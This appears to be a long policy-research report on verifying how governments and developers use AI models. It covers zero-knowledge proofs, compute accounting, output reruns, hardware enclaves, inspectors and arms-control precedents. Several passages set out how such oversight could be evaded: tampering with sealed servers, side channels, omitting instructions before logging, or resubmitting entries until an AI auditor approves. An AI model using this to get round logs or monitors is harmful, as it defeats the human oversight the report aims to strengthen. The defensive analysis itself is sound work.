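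Whether an auditor can prove a violation therefore depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule forbids one purpose, an auditor may be able to prove that an official obeyed it, by ruling that purpose out, but can't prove from the log alone that he broke it. The auditor can prove a violation when the rule permits only certain purposes, by ruling out every one of them. The legislature would therefore do better to require that officials use the model only for purposes in a published mandate than to forbid entrenchment. The tax officials would then have to explain how data on newspaper advertising helped them find unpaid tax. If they could have found just as much without it, they broke the rule, whatever their motive.

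This test assumes that officials plan rationally and that the auditor has modelled their work correctly, so a clumsy official could look corrupt. Mixed motives are a harder problem. A tax audit of a newspaper owner who does owe money both raises revenue and frightens a critic, and Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty when someone pursues several purposes at once.

*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) estimates how much of a real privacy law a program could check. It covers the 84 clauses of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, that govern sending patients' information. By its estimate, the program could settle every condition in 17 clauses, at least 80% of the conditions in another 24, and a smaller share in the remaining 43. The program returns a list of the conditions it can't settle, which people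 then have to judge. For example, a hospital may report a death to the police if it believes the death was suspicious, and a program generally can't tell what the hospital believed.

The same division of labour would suit the developer's log, but a rule against entrenching a government would probably leave much more to judgement than HIPAA, which is a detailed law about a fairly narrow activity.

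### Reviewers who read the same standard differently

Government reviewers check records of the American searches of foreign-intelligence data described earlier against something close to a purpose test. According to Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), analysts may search for an American's data when they believe the search is reasonably likely to return useful information for investigations.

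An inspector general's report described by EPIC (2022), a privacy group, found that the FBI's lawyers and the Justice Department's reviewers often disagreed over basic definitions. A senior reviewer said the FBI took a much broader approach to searches because it misunderstood the standard. Giving both offices the same records could not have settled a disagreement about what the standard meant.

The results later improved. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, followed years of documented problems. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the Justice Department found 98.6% of searches for Americans' information compliant, and that most of the errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes. Just Security points out that the government's published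 totals include only known searches. The case suggests that reviewers can check a log of use against a loose standard, but the compliance rate depends on whose reading of the standard they adopt.

### Proving a judgement without showing the records

If the answer depends on an inspector's judgement, the developer may want to prove to the regulator that the judgement was favourable without revealing what the inspector judged. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies when this is possible.

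They consider oracle-aided computations, which are procedures that have to put questions to an outside source and use its answers. The source, called an oracle, might be a doctor's opinion, a laboratory test or the web. Call the procedure *D*, the oracle *f*, the public conclusion *x* and the confidential records *w*. The developer wants to prove that it has records for which

*D*ᶠ(*x*, *w*) = 1

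meaning that the procedure, using the oracle's answers, accepts the conclusion. In the running example, *w* is the log and *f* is the inspector's opinion of each instruction. The conclusion *x* is the statement that no instruction served to entrench the government, together with the published root that identifies the log.

Chiesa and colleagues prove two theorems:

- **Impossibility.** No zero-knowledge method works for every oracle-aided computation, even if the checker may take much longer than the computation itself. This remains true under a weaker kind of privacy, in which the checker may learn part of the confidential data but not enough to recover all of it.
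- **Signed answers.** If the oracle signs each answer together with the question, every oracle-aided computation has a zero-knowledge proof that is also quick to check. The only other requirement is a secure hash function.

The impossibility proof uses a table of random bits. Each row has a label, and the prover claims to know the label of a row that contains only zeros. That label is the secret. Here is a tiny version:

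| Row label | Real table | Cheater's table |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 0 | 1 0 |
| 01 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| 10 | 1 1 | 0 0 |
| 11 | 0 1 | 0 1 |

The real table has no row of zeros, so the claim is false. The cheater pretends that row 10 contains zeros and sends the same messages an honest prover would send if it did. A reliable checker has to accept the honest prover and reject the cheater. The two cases differ only in row 10, so the checker has to look at that row, and it can do so only by asking for its label, which is the secret. A full-sized table has far too many rows to search, so the checker could find the right one only if the prover's messages had revealed it.

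Chiesa and colleagues compare this to drug development. Each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means the molecule passed. A business partner who wants to repeat a test has to submit the molecule, which is the trade secret. Similarly, a regulator who wanted to confirm the inspector's opinion of an instruction would need to see the instruction.

The theorem also covers debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both systems know the secret, either could reveal it. If only one knows it, the judge and the other system act as a single checker, and the same argument applies.

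The impossibility is less sweeping in practice because an inspector's judgements follow patterns. The bits in the table are random and independent, so the other rows give no clue about row 10. But an inspector who objects to a profile of one journalist will probably object to a profile of another, and a regulator could learn a lot about her standards from invented examples. The theorem doesn't rule out private methods for particular kinds of judgement. It also isn't an obstacle when the judge is an AI model with committed weights, because the judgement is then an ordinary calculation that the developer could prove with the methods described earlier.

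### An inspector who signs her answers

The theorem about signed answers suggests how the developer could use a human judgement in a proof:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its log.
2. A court-appointed inspector reads each entry and answers an agreed question, such as "Could this instruction help to punish a critic of the government?" She signs the entry, the question and her answer together. An AI auditor in an enclave could do the same.
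3. The developer keeps the signed answers and makes a zero-knowledge proof that every entry under the published root has a validly signed "no".
4. The regulator checks the proof using the inspector's public key. It doesn't see the entries or need to contact her.

A foreign government or a later court could check the same proof, so one confidential reading could serve many overseers. The developer couldn't leave out an entry that received a "yes", because the proof must cover the whole committed log. Chiesa and colleagues kept their construction simple to show that it is feasible, and they expect newer proof systems to make it efficient.

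The regulator now has to trust the signer, who sees the confidential material, to answer truthfully, protect her key and keep what she read private. If someone bribed her to sign false answers, the proof would still be valid.

The theorem assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but an AI auditor might not, as the changed answers in Rowstron's test suggest. The developer could then resubmit an entry until it received a "no" and use only that answer. To prevent this, the auditor should sign one answer for each entry and return the same one if anybody asks again.

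A signer who judged each entry separately would also miss the plan to punish newspapers' advertisers, because each request was harmless on its own. To catch it, she would have to judge whole projects, and the proof would have to show that every entry belonged to a project she had examined.

### A trial with planted abuses

A blind trial could help show how much an audit loses by checking exact claims. An organisation would lend a real log of AI use, and a separate team would plant abuses in it without telling the auditors how many there were or what they looked like. Because the team wrote the abuses, it would know their purpose, which an auditor can't establish from a log alone.

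The organisers should plant abuses that include undisguised requests of a listed type, disguised requests, and projects split over many entries, along with innocent requests that resemble each of these. One group of auditors would use exact queries, another would use AI auditors, and a third would use human readers, all with the same budget. The organisers would then compare how many abuses each group found, how many innocent entries it flagged, and how much confidential material people had to read.

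The trial would need a fairly large number of planted abuses, because chance could easily produce the difference between finding nine out of ten and finding seven. If 100 were planted, a difference between finding 90 and finding 70 would be very unlikely to be chance.

Rowstron's mismatched papers and the misuse benchmarks are partial precedents, but neither used the messy records of how a working organisation uses AI.

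If exact queries found nearly as many planted abuses as human readers, overseers could rely mainly on enclaves and proofs, and very few people would need to see the records. If only the human readers noticed the split-up projects, an overseer worried about entrenchment would need inspectors with wide access, even though they would learn many of the secrets that structured transparency is meant to protect.

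## Can overseers know that the record is complete?

A trial with planted abuses would test how well auditors search a log, but not whether the log is complete. If the chief executive's office sends the model an instruction while the log is switched off, the root and proofs published for that day will still be valid.

Completeness is harder to support than the other three claims because the developer has to show that nothing was left out. The developer can support the others by producing a model's hash, an entry or two signatures, but no entry can prove that another isn't missing. The evidence for completeness therefore has to come from outside the log, from the chips that did the work, the electricity they used or the people who ran them.

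In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into four checks. The overseer has to confirm that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat would choose the weakest point, so if three of the checks would catch a violation 99% of the time and the other only 20%, the overall chance of detection is about 20%. An audit of one developer's site can cover the first three checks, but it can't rule out use on machines elsewhere.

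### Adding up the computing power

Computing-power accounting means declaring all the work done on a known set of chips and checking that the total matches what the chips could have done. Chips are easier to account for than models or data, which take up little physical space.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 chips, which provide 2,208,000 chip-hours over a 92-day quarter. If the developer declares work that accounts for 90% of those hours, 220,800 chip-hours remain unexplained, equivalent to 100 chips running all quarter.

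Some of the missing time may have an innocent explanation, such as repairs, crashed jobs or a quiet weekend. The regulator may also have misjudged how efficiently the chips work. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical peak, depending on the task and the software. One of their methods uses this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

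If the regulator assumes that the chips run at 50% of their peak speed and an honest developer manages only 45%, a tenth of the chip-hours will appear to be missing. The weather also has a small effect on speed, which varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained its Llama 3 models.

Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

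A gap therefore doesn't prove that anyone hid work, but it does limit how much they could have hidden. If the declarations are true and the regulator hasn't underestimated the number of chips, undeclared work can't have taken more than 220,800 chip-hours. This would rule out a secret training run that needed 500 chips for the whole quarter.

The limit is much less useful for single instructions. Suppose all the declared work went into answering the ten million instructions in the log, at about 12 chip-minutes each. The missing tenth would be enough to answer another 1.1 million, and even a gap of 1% would leave room for more than 100,000. Ten requests for a hidden loyalty would need only two chip-hours, about a millionth of the total.

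Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to estimate the total. The regulator could work out the number of operations from the chips' power use, or check whether power use over time fits the declared jobs. If a gap remained, they suggest that the regulator first ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt.

### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

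The total means little if some of the declared work never happened, so the regulator could pick jobs at random and rerun them on trusted machines. If a tenth of the declared work were fictitious, 29 reruns would give the regulator a 95% chance of finding some of it. This assumes that each job's chance of being picked is proportional to its computing time and that each rerun gives a clear answer.

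Baker and colleagues propose keeping the material confidential by using small clusters of chips that both sides help to secure. The regulator would supply and operate the machines, and the developer would control what information left the room.

Reruns don't always give a clear answer, because rounding differences can make an honest rerun produce different text. Solberg's whole-number version avoids these differences. Rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that order can vary with the server's workload. For example, suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the sum back to 100, and adding another 0.4 does the same. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word depends on that one.

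*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt on the same software produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose its most likely next token. The paper's method tolerates such differences. Models usually add random numbers to the scores of the next tokens and pick the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, the value that determines those random numbers, they should nearly always pick the same token.

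The checker feeds the original prompt and the whole reply into a trusted copy of the model. For each token in the reply, it calculates

δ = highest total score − total score of the token in the reply

Suppose the checker's totals are 2.20 for "reject", 2.19 for "refuse" and 0.70 for "approve". If the reply contains "reject", δ is zero. If it contains "refuse", δ is 0.01, which rounding might explain. If it contains "approve", δ is 1.50, which is much more suspicious. The checker averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. Checking a reply this way takes less computing time than generating it again, because a model can typically process existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

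In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation from honest runs. A second version compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values and reached the same score with two tokens. But the provider has to supply the fingerprints, and they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

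Smaller changes were harder to detect when the provider and checker used different hardware. With one model, differences between two types of GPU partly hid a slight change in how randomly the model chose its words. An average over hundreds of tokens could also miss a change to a single word, as Song's proofs could. Karvonen and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to rare, large differences.

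Another approach is to remove the variation. In *LLM-42* (2026), the model generates text normally, then replays the tokens under fixed conditions. The system releases only the tokens that pass this check and goes back to correct any that don't. *EigenAI* (2026) aims for reruns that agree bit for bit, so a checker can test whether two outputs are equal. Baker and colleagues, like Solberg, suggest using whole-number arithmetic. These approaches could make disputes easier to settle, but Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary where providers use several types of chip and their own software.

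Jin and colleagues' system repeats parts of a calculation inside an enclave and allows for small rounding differences. The customer chooses which parts to repeat only after the provider has committed to its records. The enclave can check a large model one block at a time.

All of these methods need somebody to keep the instructions. Where contracts forbid the developer to retain data, the customer could keep the text. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead store data for only a few days. That might be long enough for a rerun, but not for a court that asks questions years later. They also suggest storing only a random sample of records. The developer would send the overseer hashes of its records, and the overseer would pick some at random without seeing the text. The developer would then keep only the matching records for a later check.

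Reruns can show that the declared work was real and used the approved model. With an accurate total of the computing power used, overseers can also set an upper limit on how much could have gone into anything else, but reruns can't reveal an instruction that nobody declared.

### Watching the chips from outside the log

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early system for observing chips independently, to enforce rules on large training runs. At random moments, each chip would take a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and save the snapshot's hash. The developer would keep a record of how it trained each model, and inspectors would check that this record explained the snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

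Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Shavit calculates that if a developer had 1,000 modern chips, seven inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 30 times smaller, would require 243 inspections a year.

The method does not work for single instructions. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, so the chance that one falls within the two chip-hours needed for ten hidden-loyalty requests is below 1%. Even if one did, it would show the approved model's weights, not what anyone had asked the model to do.

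Baker and colleagues combine several kinds of observation into six layers of verification. Each layer is meant to verify compliance largely on its own, so if one fails, the others may still work.

| Layer | Purpose | Readiness in 2025 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make chips sign a record of their work | Some features were common, but probably not secure enough | Long; may require replacing millions of chips |
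| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Analysis unsolved | Depends partly on redesigning nearby hardware |
| Physical sensors | Use power and other measurements to check the declared total | Methods incomplete | Under a year for the accounting method, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*; extra time to make and install sensors |
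| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations | Close to ready | Little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Find contradictions between staff accounts and declarations | Established in other fields | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Look for violations without the audited party's help | Already in use | Little for states with capable agencies |

The estimate of under a year seems optimistic for a complete system. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states couldn't yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their proposal would require special-purpose hardware in data centres and a separate facility for confidential analysis, checked by both sides. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems were receiving little or no work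 in early 2025.

Chip features and network taps are the most promising layers for everyday use. Baker and colleagues think both might work even for small deployments, because they can observe a chip's code and data directly. They doubt that physical sensors would be reliable at that scale, since a small amount of use would fall within the margin of error.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would be attached to AI chips and issue "receipts" showing what data the chips processed and how. An overseer could compare these receipts with the log, though the design still has unsolved problems. Baker and colleagues estimate that a network tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it may have to store only a sample of the traffic. A random sample could easily miss one short instruction.

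### Asking the people who work there

Employees may know about an instruction even if it was never logged. An engineer might remember being asked to switch off the log, or an analyst might notice that a project he worked on is missing from the declared total. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees check the declarations that concern their own work. Representatives of the developer and the overseer would be in the room but would not see the employee's screen.

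To protect whistleblowers, the developer would regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the overseer. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody would stand out by staying longer to report something. Rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues. To discourage false allegations, they suggest paying only when independent evidence supports the claim.

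The overseer could also use interviews to test the log, by asking 200 employees each to recall an instruction they had sent during the quarter and then searching the log for it. METR did something similar at OpenAI when it traced 100 messages from the agents' board back to the transcripts. If the log contained all 200 instructions, the overseer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such instructions were missing. This assumes that the employees' examples were a random sample. They probably wouldn't be, because someone who had sent an improper instruction would be unlikely to mention it. The test is therefore better at finding a faulty log than a deliberate omission.

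Whistleblowing works best when a violation involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding many data-centre staff. But a single instruction to a finished model may involve only the person who typed it. Baker and colleagues consider staff-based methods unlikely to be reliable for such small-scale use, and they warn that automation could leave even fewer potential witnesses. Still, an informant who named a date could help inspectors choose which power readings and server records to examine.

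### From training runs to everyday use

Shavit's system and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* deal mainly with training. Shavit excludes the use of finished models, partly because people can copy them and run them on ordinary computers, and monitoring those computers would intrude on private life. Harack and colleagues also consider treaties on deployment. Baker and colleagues cover both training and use, but mainly when they involve thousands of advanced chips running for several months. The developer's 1,000 chips would fall below that threshold.

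The tools that check a model's replies by rerunning it are closer to everyday use, since Karvonen and colleagues and Jin and colleagues designed theirs for customers of AI services. But those customers have the reply they want to check, while an overseer looking for unlogged use has neither the instruction nor the reply.

For everyday use, controlling the model may be more practical than accounting for every chip-hour. Baker and colleagues mention keeping every copy of a model's weights encrypted so that only chips with suitable security features can decrypt them. If those chips also had to record each job before running it, the model couldn't answer an instruction without leaving a record. Baker and colleagues also suggest chip storage that can only count upwards, which could help reveal missing records. If a chip's counter showed 5,000 jobs and the developer produced 4,990 records, the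 regulator would know that ten were missing.

This would support the narrower claim that the log contains every instruction sent to one particular model on approved chips. If the chips were secure, it would catch small omissions that power readings would miss. It would not cover other models, or copies made before the encryption began, so the developer would need to set up the system before the model finished training.

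## Who must still be trusted under each arrangement?

Each way of checking the developer's log depends on somebody's honesty. For example, a chip that counts its own jobs is useful only if its owner can't tamper with it, and in an audit the owner may be the suspect. The approaches differ in who must be trusted and in how likely the overseer is to discover misplaced trust.

| Approach | Who must be honest | What fails if they are not | Would anyone notice? |
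|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | The chip maker, anyone with physical access to the machines, and the people who approved the software | The attestation may be false, so somebody could have changed the search or read the log | Probably not from the attestation; a broken seal or a second run elsewhere might show it |
| Committed logs | Whoever writes each entry, and enough of the witnesses | The log may be false or incomplete from the start | Later edits would show; false or missing entries would need outside evidence |
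| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whoever supplied the records, anyone whose signed judgement the proof uses, and the programmers of the proof software | A valid proof may describe a false record | Not from the proof |
| Human intermediaries | The inspectors and whoever appoints them | Inspectors may hide a finding or leak a secret | Leaks often come out; hidden findings rarely do unless somebody else reads the same entries |
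| AI auditors | Whoever trained the model, chose it and wrote its instructions, plus everyone its enclave depends on | The model may overlook abuses | Sometimes, if people or a second model check a sample |

### Enclaves in the developer's own building

Chip makers designed enclaves for data centres mainly to protect customers from the cloud company that rents them the machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that monitoring the use of AI chips is a different problem, because the users could be the attackers. A company that could lose its government contracts would probably spend little on an attack and badly want to avoid discovery, while a state determined to break a treaty might spend heavily and not care who found out.

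The chip makers openly exclude some attacks. The *SEV-SNP Overview* says AMD's enclaves don't protect against advanced physical attacks on a running machine, denial of service, or certain side channels, which are indirect signs, such as timing, of what a program is doing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists basic physical attacks, but not sophisticated ones, among those NVIDIA's GPUs should withstand. A technical paper by Intel (2026) rates how well two modes of its memory protection resist physical attackers. Both modes give partial protection against reading data, only one gives even partial protection against altering it, and neither prevents an attacker from putting back old data.

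Researchers with physical access have defeated the protections of current enclaves. AMD (2025) said it planned no fix because such attacks are outside its threat model, and Intel (2025) said the same exclusion applied to its newer server processors. Makers do sometimes fix such problems anyway, as AMD did in December 2025 when it released fixes for a different problem that also required physical access.

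Intel rates its protection against physical attackers as weaker at preventing tampering than at keeping data secret. This is a bigger problem for an audit than for an ordinary cloud customer, who mainly wants secrecy. In an audit, the developer already knows what is in its own log, and the regulator mainly needs to know that nobody altered the search or its answer.

The developer might also use side channels to learn the regulator's search terms. AMD considers known side channels outside its threat model and advises programmers to write code that leaks less information. Denial of service is a smaller worry, because the regulator would notice if the developer switched off the machine. Baker and colleagues suggest that overseers could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

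The regulator can avoid most of the hardware problem for the search by having the developer send the encrypted log to an enclave in somebody else's building. The servers that answer the ten million instructions are harder to move, and they also write the log. If the developer could tamper with one of these servers, it could omit an instruction before anyone committed to the log.

### Protecting the hardware from its owner

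A third party could hold the machines, and cloud companies already rent out suitable ones. However, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, point out that an attestation shows what software is running but not where the chip is. The developer could promise to use a reputable data centre but run the enclave on its own premises. Their design adds evidence from a security chip that the cloud company certifies, and ties that evidence to the enclave's attestation so that both must come from the same machine. They built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors and report little loss of speed. AMD's enclaves don't yet record enough about the software they run for the design to work.

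Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose far more from damage to its reputation than it could gain by tampering. That seems reasonable when the company has no stake in the result, but less convincing when it also owns the model, as Google did in the double-blind tests, or when the audited party is a government that buys a lot of the company's services.

If the servers stay in the developer's building, the regulator could seal them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes tamper-evident housing, which shows that somebody has interfered with a chip, from tamper-responsive housing, which disables the chip before the tampering succeeds. Tamper-evident housing could use seals and round-the-clock cameras, and many data centres already have the cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*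 rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but warns that they only detect tampering, so somebody must be able to penalise it.

Tamper-responsive housing for AI chips is further away. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. Engineers would also have to adapt the designs to the heat that AI chips produce.

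Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. But one server is enough to answer ten requests for a hidden loyalty. Suppose the developer's 1,000 chips are in 125 servers, and it has opened one of them. An inspector who checked 12 of the servers' seals at random would have only about a 10% chance of choosing that server, so she would do better to check all 125.

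Building the protections into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in the most advanced AI work, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. They don't estimate the cost, but guess that developers might tolerate an increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support.

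### Chip makers and their governments

Anyone who controlled the keys a chip maker uses to certify its chips could make a fake enclave pass as genuine. The maker also approves some of the software. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. This prevents the developer from loading its own firmware, but NVIDIA, or a government able to give it orders, could sign a version with a deliberate flaw.

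Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so a Chinese overseer relying on their enclaves would have to trust the US government as well. An American court auditing an American intelligence agency would have a similar problem, because the agency is part of the government that could pressure the chip makers. Trask, Messing and colleagues note that the closed firmware in the main processor is the same for every user, so a cloud operator can't alter it to target one of them. Every copy could still contain a flaw introduced by the manufacturer.

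Using chips from several makers would reduce the need to trust any one of them for a correct answer. For a dedicated processor that monitors AI chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest running the same instructions on versions from different manufacturers and comparing the results. Similarly, the regulator could run its search in both an Intel enclave and an AMD one, provided the two sides first removed the rounding differences that can change a model's answers. If only one maker had cheated, the answers might differ. But anyone who could break either enclave could read the log, so adding the second would make the log less secure. The two machines might also use GPUs from the same company, which would still have to be trusted.

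Revoking a leaked key can limit the damage if people stop accepting it quickly. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a security practitioner's critical history of the technology, notes that some vulnerable machines still passed as trusted months after their flaws became public. In CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, a test on Google Cloud, isolation and attestation worked as intended, but one method of storing keys had no way to revoke them.

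If the chips allowed it, the parties could also revoke the manufacturer's right to approve software and give that right to a body they all accept. Petrie and Aarne's proposed processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had approved it, rather than on the manufacturer's signature alone.

Public logs of approved software are probably the cheapest remedy, and Apple already uses one. Trask, Messing and colleagues explain that if outsiders can rebuild the software, one honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. But "Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth" says few vendors publish the hashes that a checker would need, and CENSUS found that the source code for some of the firmware in its test was unavailable. A public log also can't show whether the chip is sound.

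The parties could inspect the chip's design together. Google's review of the software module behind Intel's enclaves, which found several new vulnerabilities, is a partial precedent. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the monitoring processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find a reliable way to make that comparison. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* identifies two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, that engineers could extend.

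### Inspectors who depend on the people they inspect

An overseer that relies on an inspector's conclusion has to trust the inspector, much as it trusts a chip maker's signature. The audited party may pay the inspector, offer her a job later, or decide whether she can come back. It can also influence the result without asking her to lie, by limiting what she examines. For example, the scope of Anderson and colleagues' review for Google left out the AMD enclaves.

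Random assignment would weaken the link between a lenient report and future work. A public body could accredit ten audit firms, draw one at random for each developer, and pay it from an industry-wide levy, so the developer couldn't reward the firm by hiring it again. The appointment should last at least a year, because inspectors need time to learn where the useful records are. The developer could offer inspectors jobs after the audit, so the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose would still matter. If conflicts of interest reduced the list to two or three competent firms, the developer could build friendly relationships with all of them.

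Dividing the records among several auditors can limit both dishonesty and leaks. In the earlier example, the AI auditor flagged about 10,000 entries, of which about nine were real abuses. Suppose four firms review those entries, and a computer sends each entry to two firms chosen at random. Each firm then sees about half of the entries.

One dishonest firm couldn't hide an abuse, because another firm would have read the same entry. If two firms conspired, the chance that a particular abuse went to those two would be one in six, since four firms can form six pairs. The chance that all nine abuses went to them would be 1/6⁹, or about one in ten million.

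The arrangement would need about eight inspectors instead of four, and twice as many people could leak any given entry. Splitting up the records could also hide a pattern. The requests that together helped to punish newspapers' advertisers might go to different firms, each of which would see only routine work. Sending each whole project to one pair of firms would help, but the developer could mislabel projects. The parties would also need to choose the pairs by public lottery, so that nobody could send an embarrassing entry to two friendly firms.

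### How much of the recursive oversight problem remains

Trask and colleagues hoped that structured transparency could remove the recursive oversight problem, in which every overseer needs an overseer. How far it succeeds depends on the approach.

Human inspectors reduce the need for trust least, because somebody still reads the secrets and decides what to report. Using several firms makes it harder for one person to abuse that position, but somebody has to accredit the firms. Commitments still require a reader, but they let a later overseer check an earlier one. An inspector who ignored an abuse in 2026, for example, couldn't stop a court from opening the same entry in 2036.

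With enclaves, no person has to read the log during the search. The overseer relies instead on the chip maker and whoever holds the machines. They may have less reason to interfere than an inspector paid by the developer, but very few people can check their work.

An AI auditor in an enclave depends on the same companies and on whoever vetted the model. It can still reduce the number of people who read secrets, because inspectors need to see only the entries the model flags.

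Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust when a program can check the claim, such as that two officers signed a request. The overseer doesn't need an inspector or chip maker to vouch for the result, but still needs evidence that the record is true and complete. If the claim depends on a person's signed judgement, the overseer also has to trust that person.

Combining the approaches can prevent a false result from getting through unless several parties conspire. This helps only if the parties are independent of one another. If the audited government can give orders to the chip maker, appoint the inspectors and choose the approved models, their separate signatures provide little more assurance than the government's signature alone.

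## Would powerful actors accept such audits, and could they undermine them?

A government that can give orders to its chip makers could also refuse the audit. Every method described so far needs the audited party to cooperate by loading the log, installing the chips or letting the inspector in. Some companies and governments would have good reasons to cooperate. Others might agree to an audit and then weaken it until it found nothing.

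### What the audited party gains and loses

An AI developer that accepts audits mainly gains credibility. A bank or foreign ministry that sends confidential work to an AI model might prefer a supplier that can prove who has access to that work. Credibility with rivals matters too, because if two developers each promise not to let a model redesign itself without human approval, neither will want to be the only one keeping the promise. Audits could show each that the other is keeping it.

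An audit may also help a company avoid stricter rules. In September 2026 six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits for advanced AI. The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* shows they accepted that lawmakers might later make these steps law. A company with a working audit would find such a law easier to obey, and could offer its own method as the standard.

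For a state, the main gain would be a rival's restraint. Suppose two governments each fear that the other will use AI to attack its nuclear command systems. Both might give up such attacks if each could check on the other. A simple inequality shows how far privacy technology could help. Let *R* be the value to one government of its rival's restraint, and *d* the amount by which mutual audits raise the chance of that restraint. Let *q* be the chance that an audit leaks secrets, *S* the damage from a leak, and *F* the value the government places on the freedom it gives up. It gains from the deal if

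*dR* > *qS* + *F*

Suppose *R* and *S* are both 100, *d* is 0.3 and *F* is 15. If the chance of a leak is 20%, the government refuses because its loss of 35 would exceed its gain of 30. If an enclave reduces that chance to 5%, the loss falls to 20 and the government accepts. But a leader who wants to use the model against domestic critics might put *F* at 40, and would refuse even if a leak were impossible.

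Better privacy would at least make a refusal stronger evidence of abuse. Suppose that ten of 100 agencies abuse their AI systems and refuse any audit. If half of the 90 honest agencies also refuse because they fear leaks, only 10 of the 55 refusals, or 18%, come from abusers. If better protection persuades all but five honest agencies to accept, the share rises to 67%. Agencies would also find it harder to justify a refusal by citing secrecy. These effects only help if someone can act on the suspicion that a refusal raises.

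Honest organisations have other reasons to hesitate. A company that commits to a log and keeps it could be embarrassed by it in court ten years later, a risk it would avoid by deleting the log after 30 days. Its lawyers may advise against creating one.

### Checking warheads without seeing them

Nuclear arms control is the longest test of whether rivals will accept such checks. An inspector wants to know that a container holds a real warhead, but the owner can't let the inspector learn how the warhead works. In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists place a gamma-ray detector against a missile launcher on the cruiser *Slava*. The detector confirmed that a nuclear warhead was inside, but such detailed readings also contain clues to a warhead's design.

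Engineers responded with the information barrier, a shielded box that holds the detector and its computer. The detector takes the full measurement, but the box shows only a green or red light. This gives the owner output privacy, much like an AI auditor that can answer only "true" or "false".

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative to let the IAEA monitor material from dismantled weapons. Its equipment would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. In 2000 American scientists demonstrated a related system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos, using a real weapon component. By the time the initiative ended in 2002, the partners had prototypes and a draft legal agreement, but neither government brought the agreement into force.

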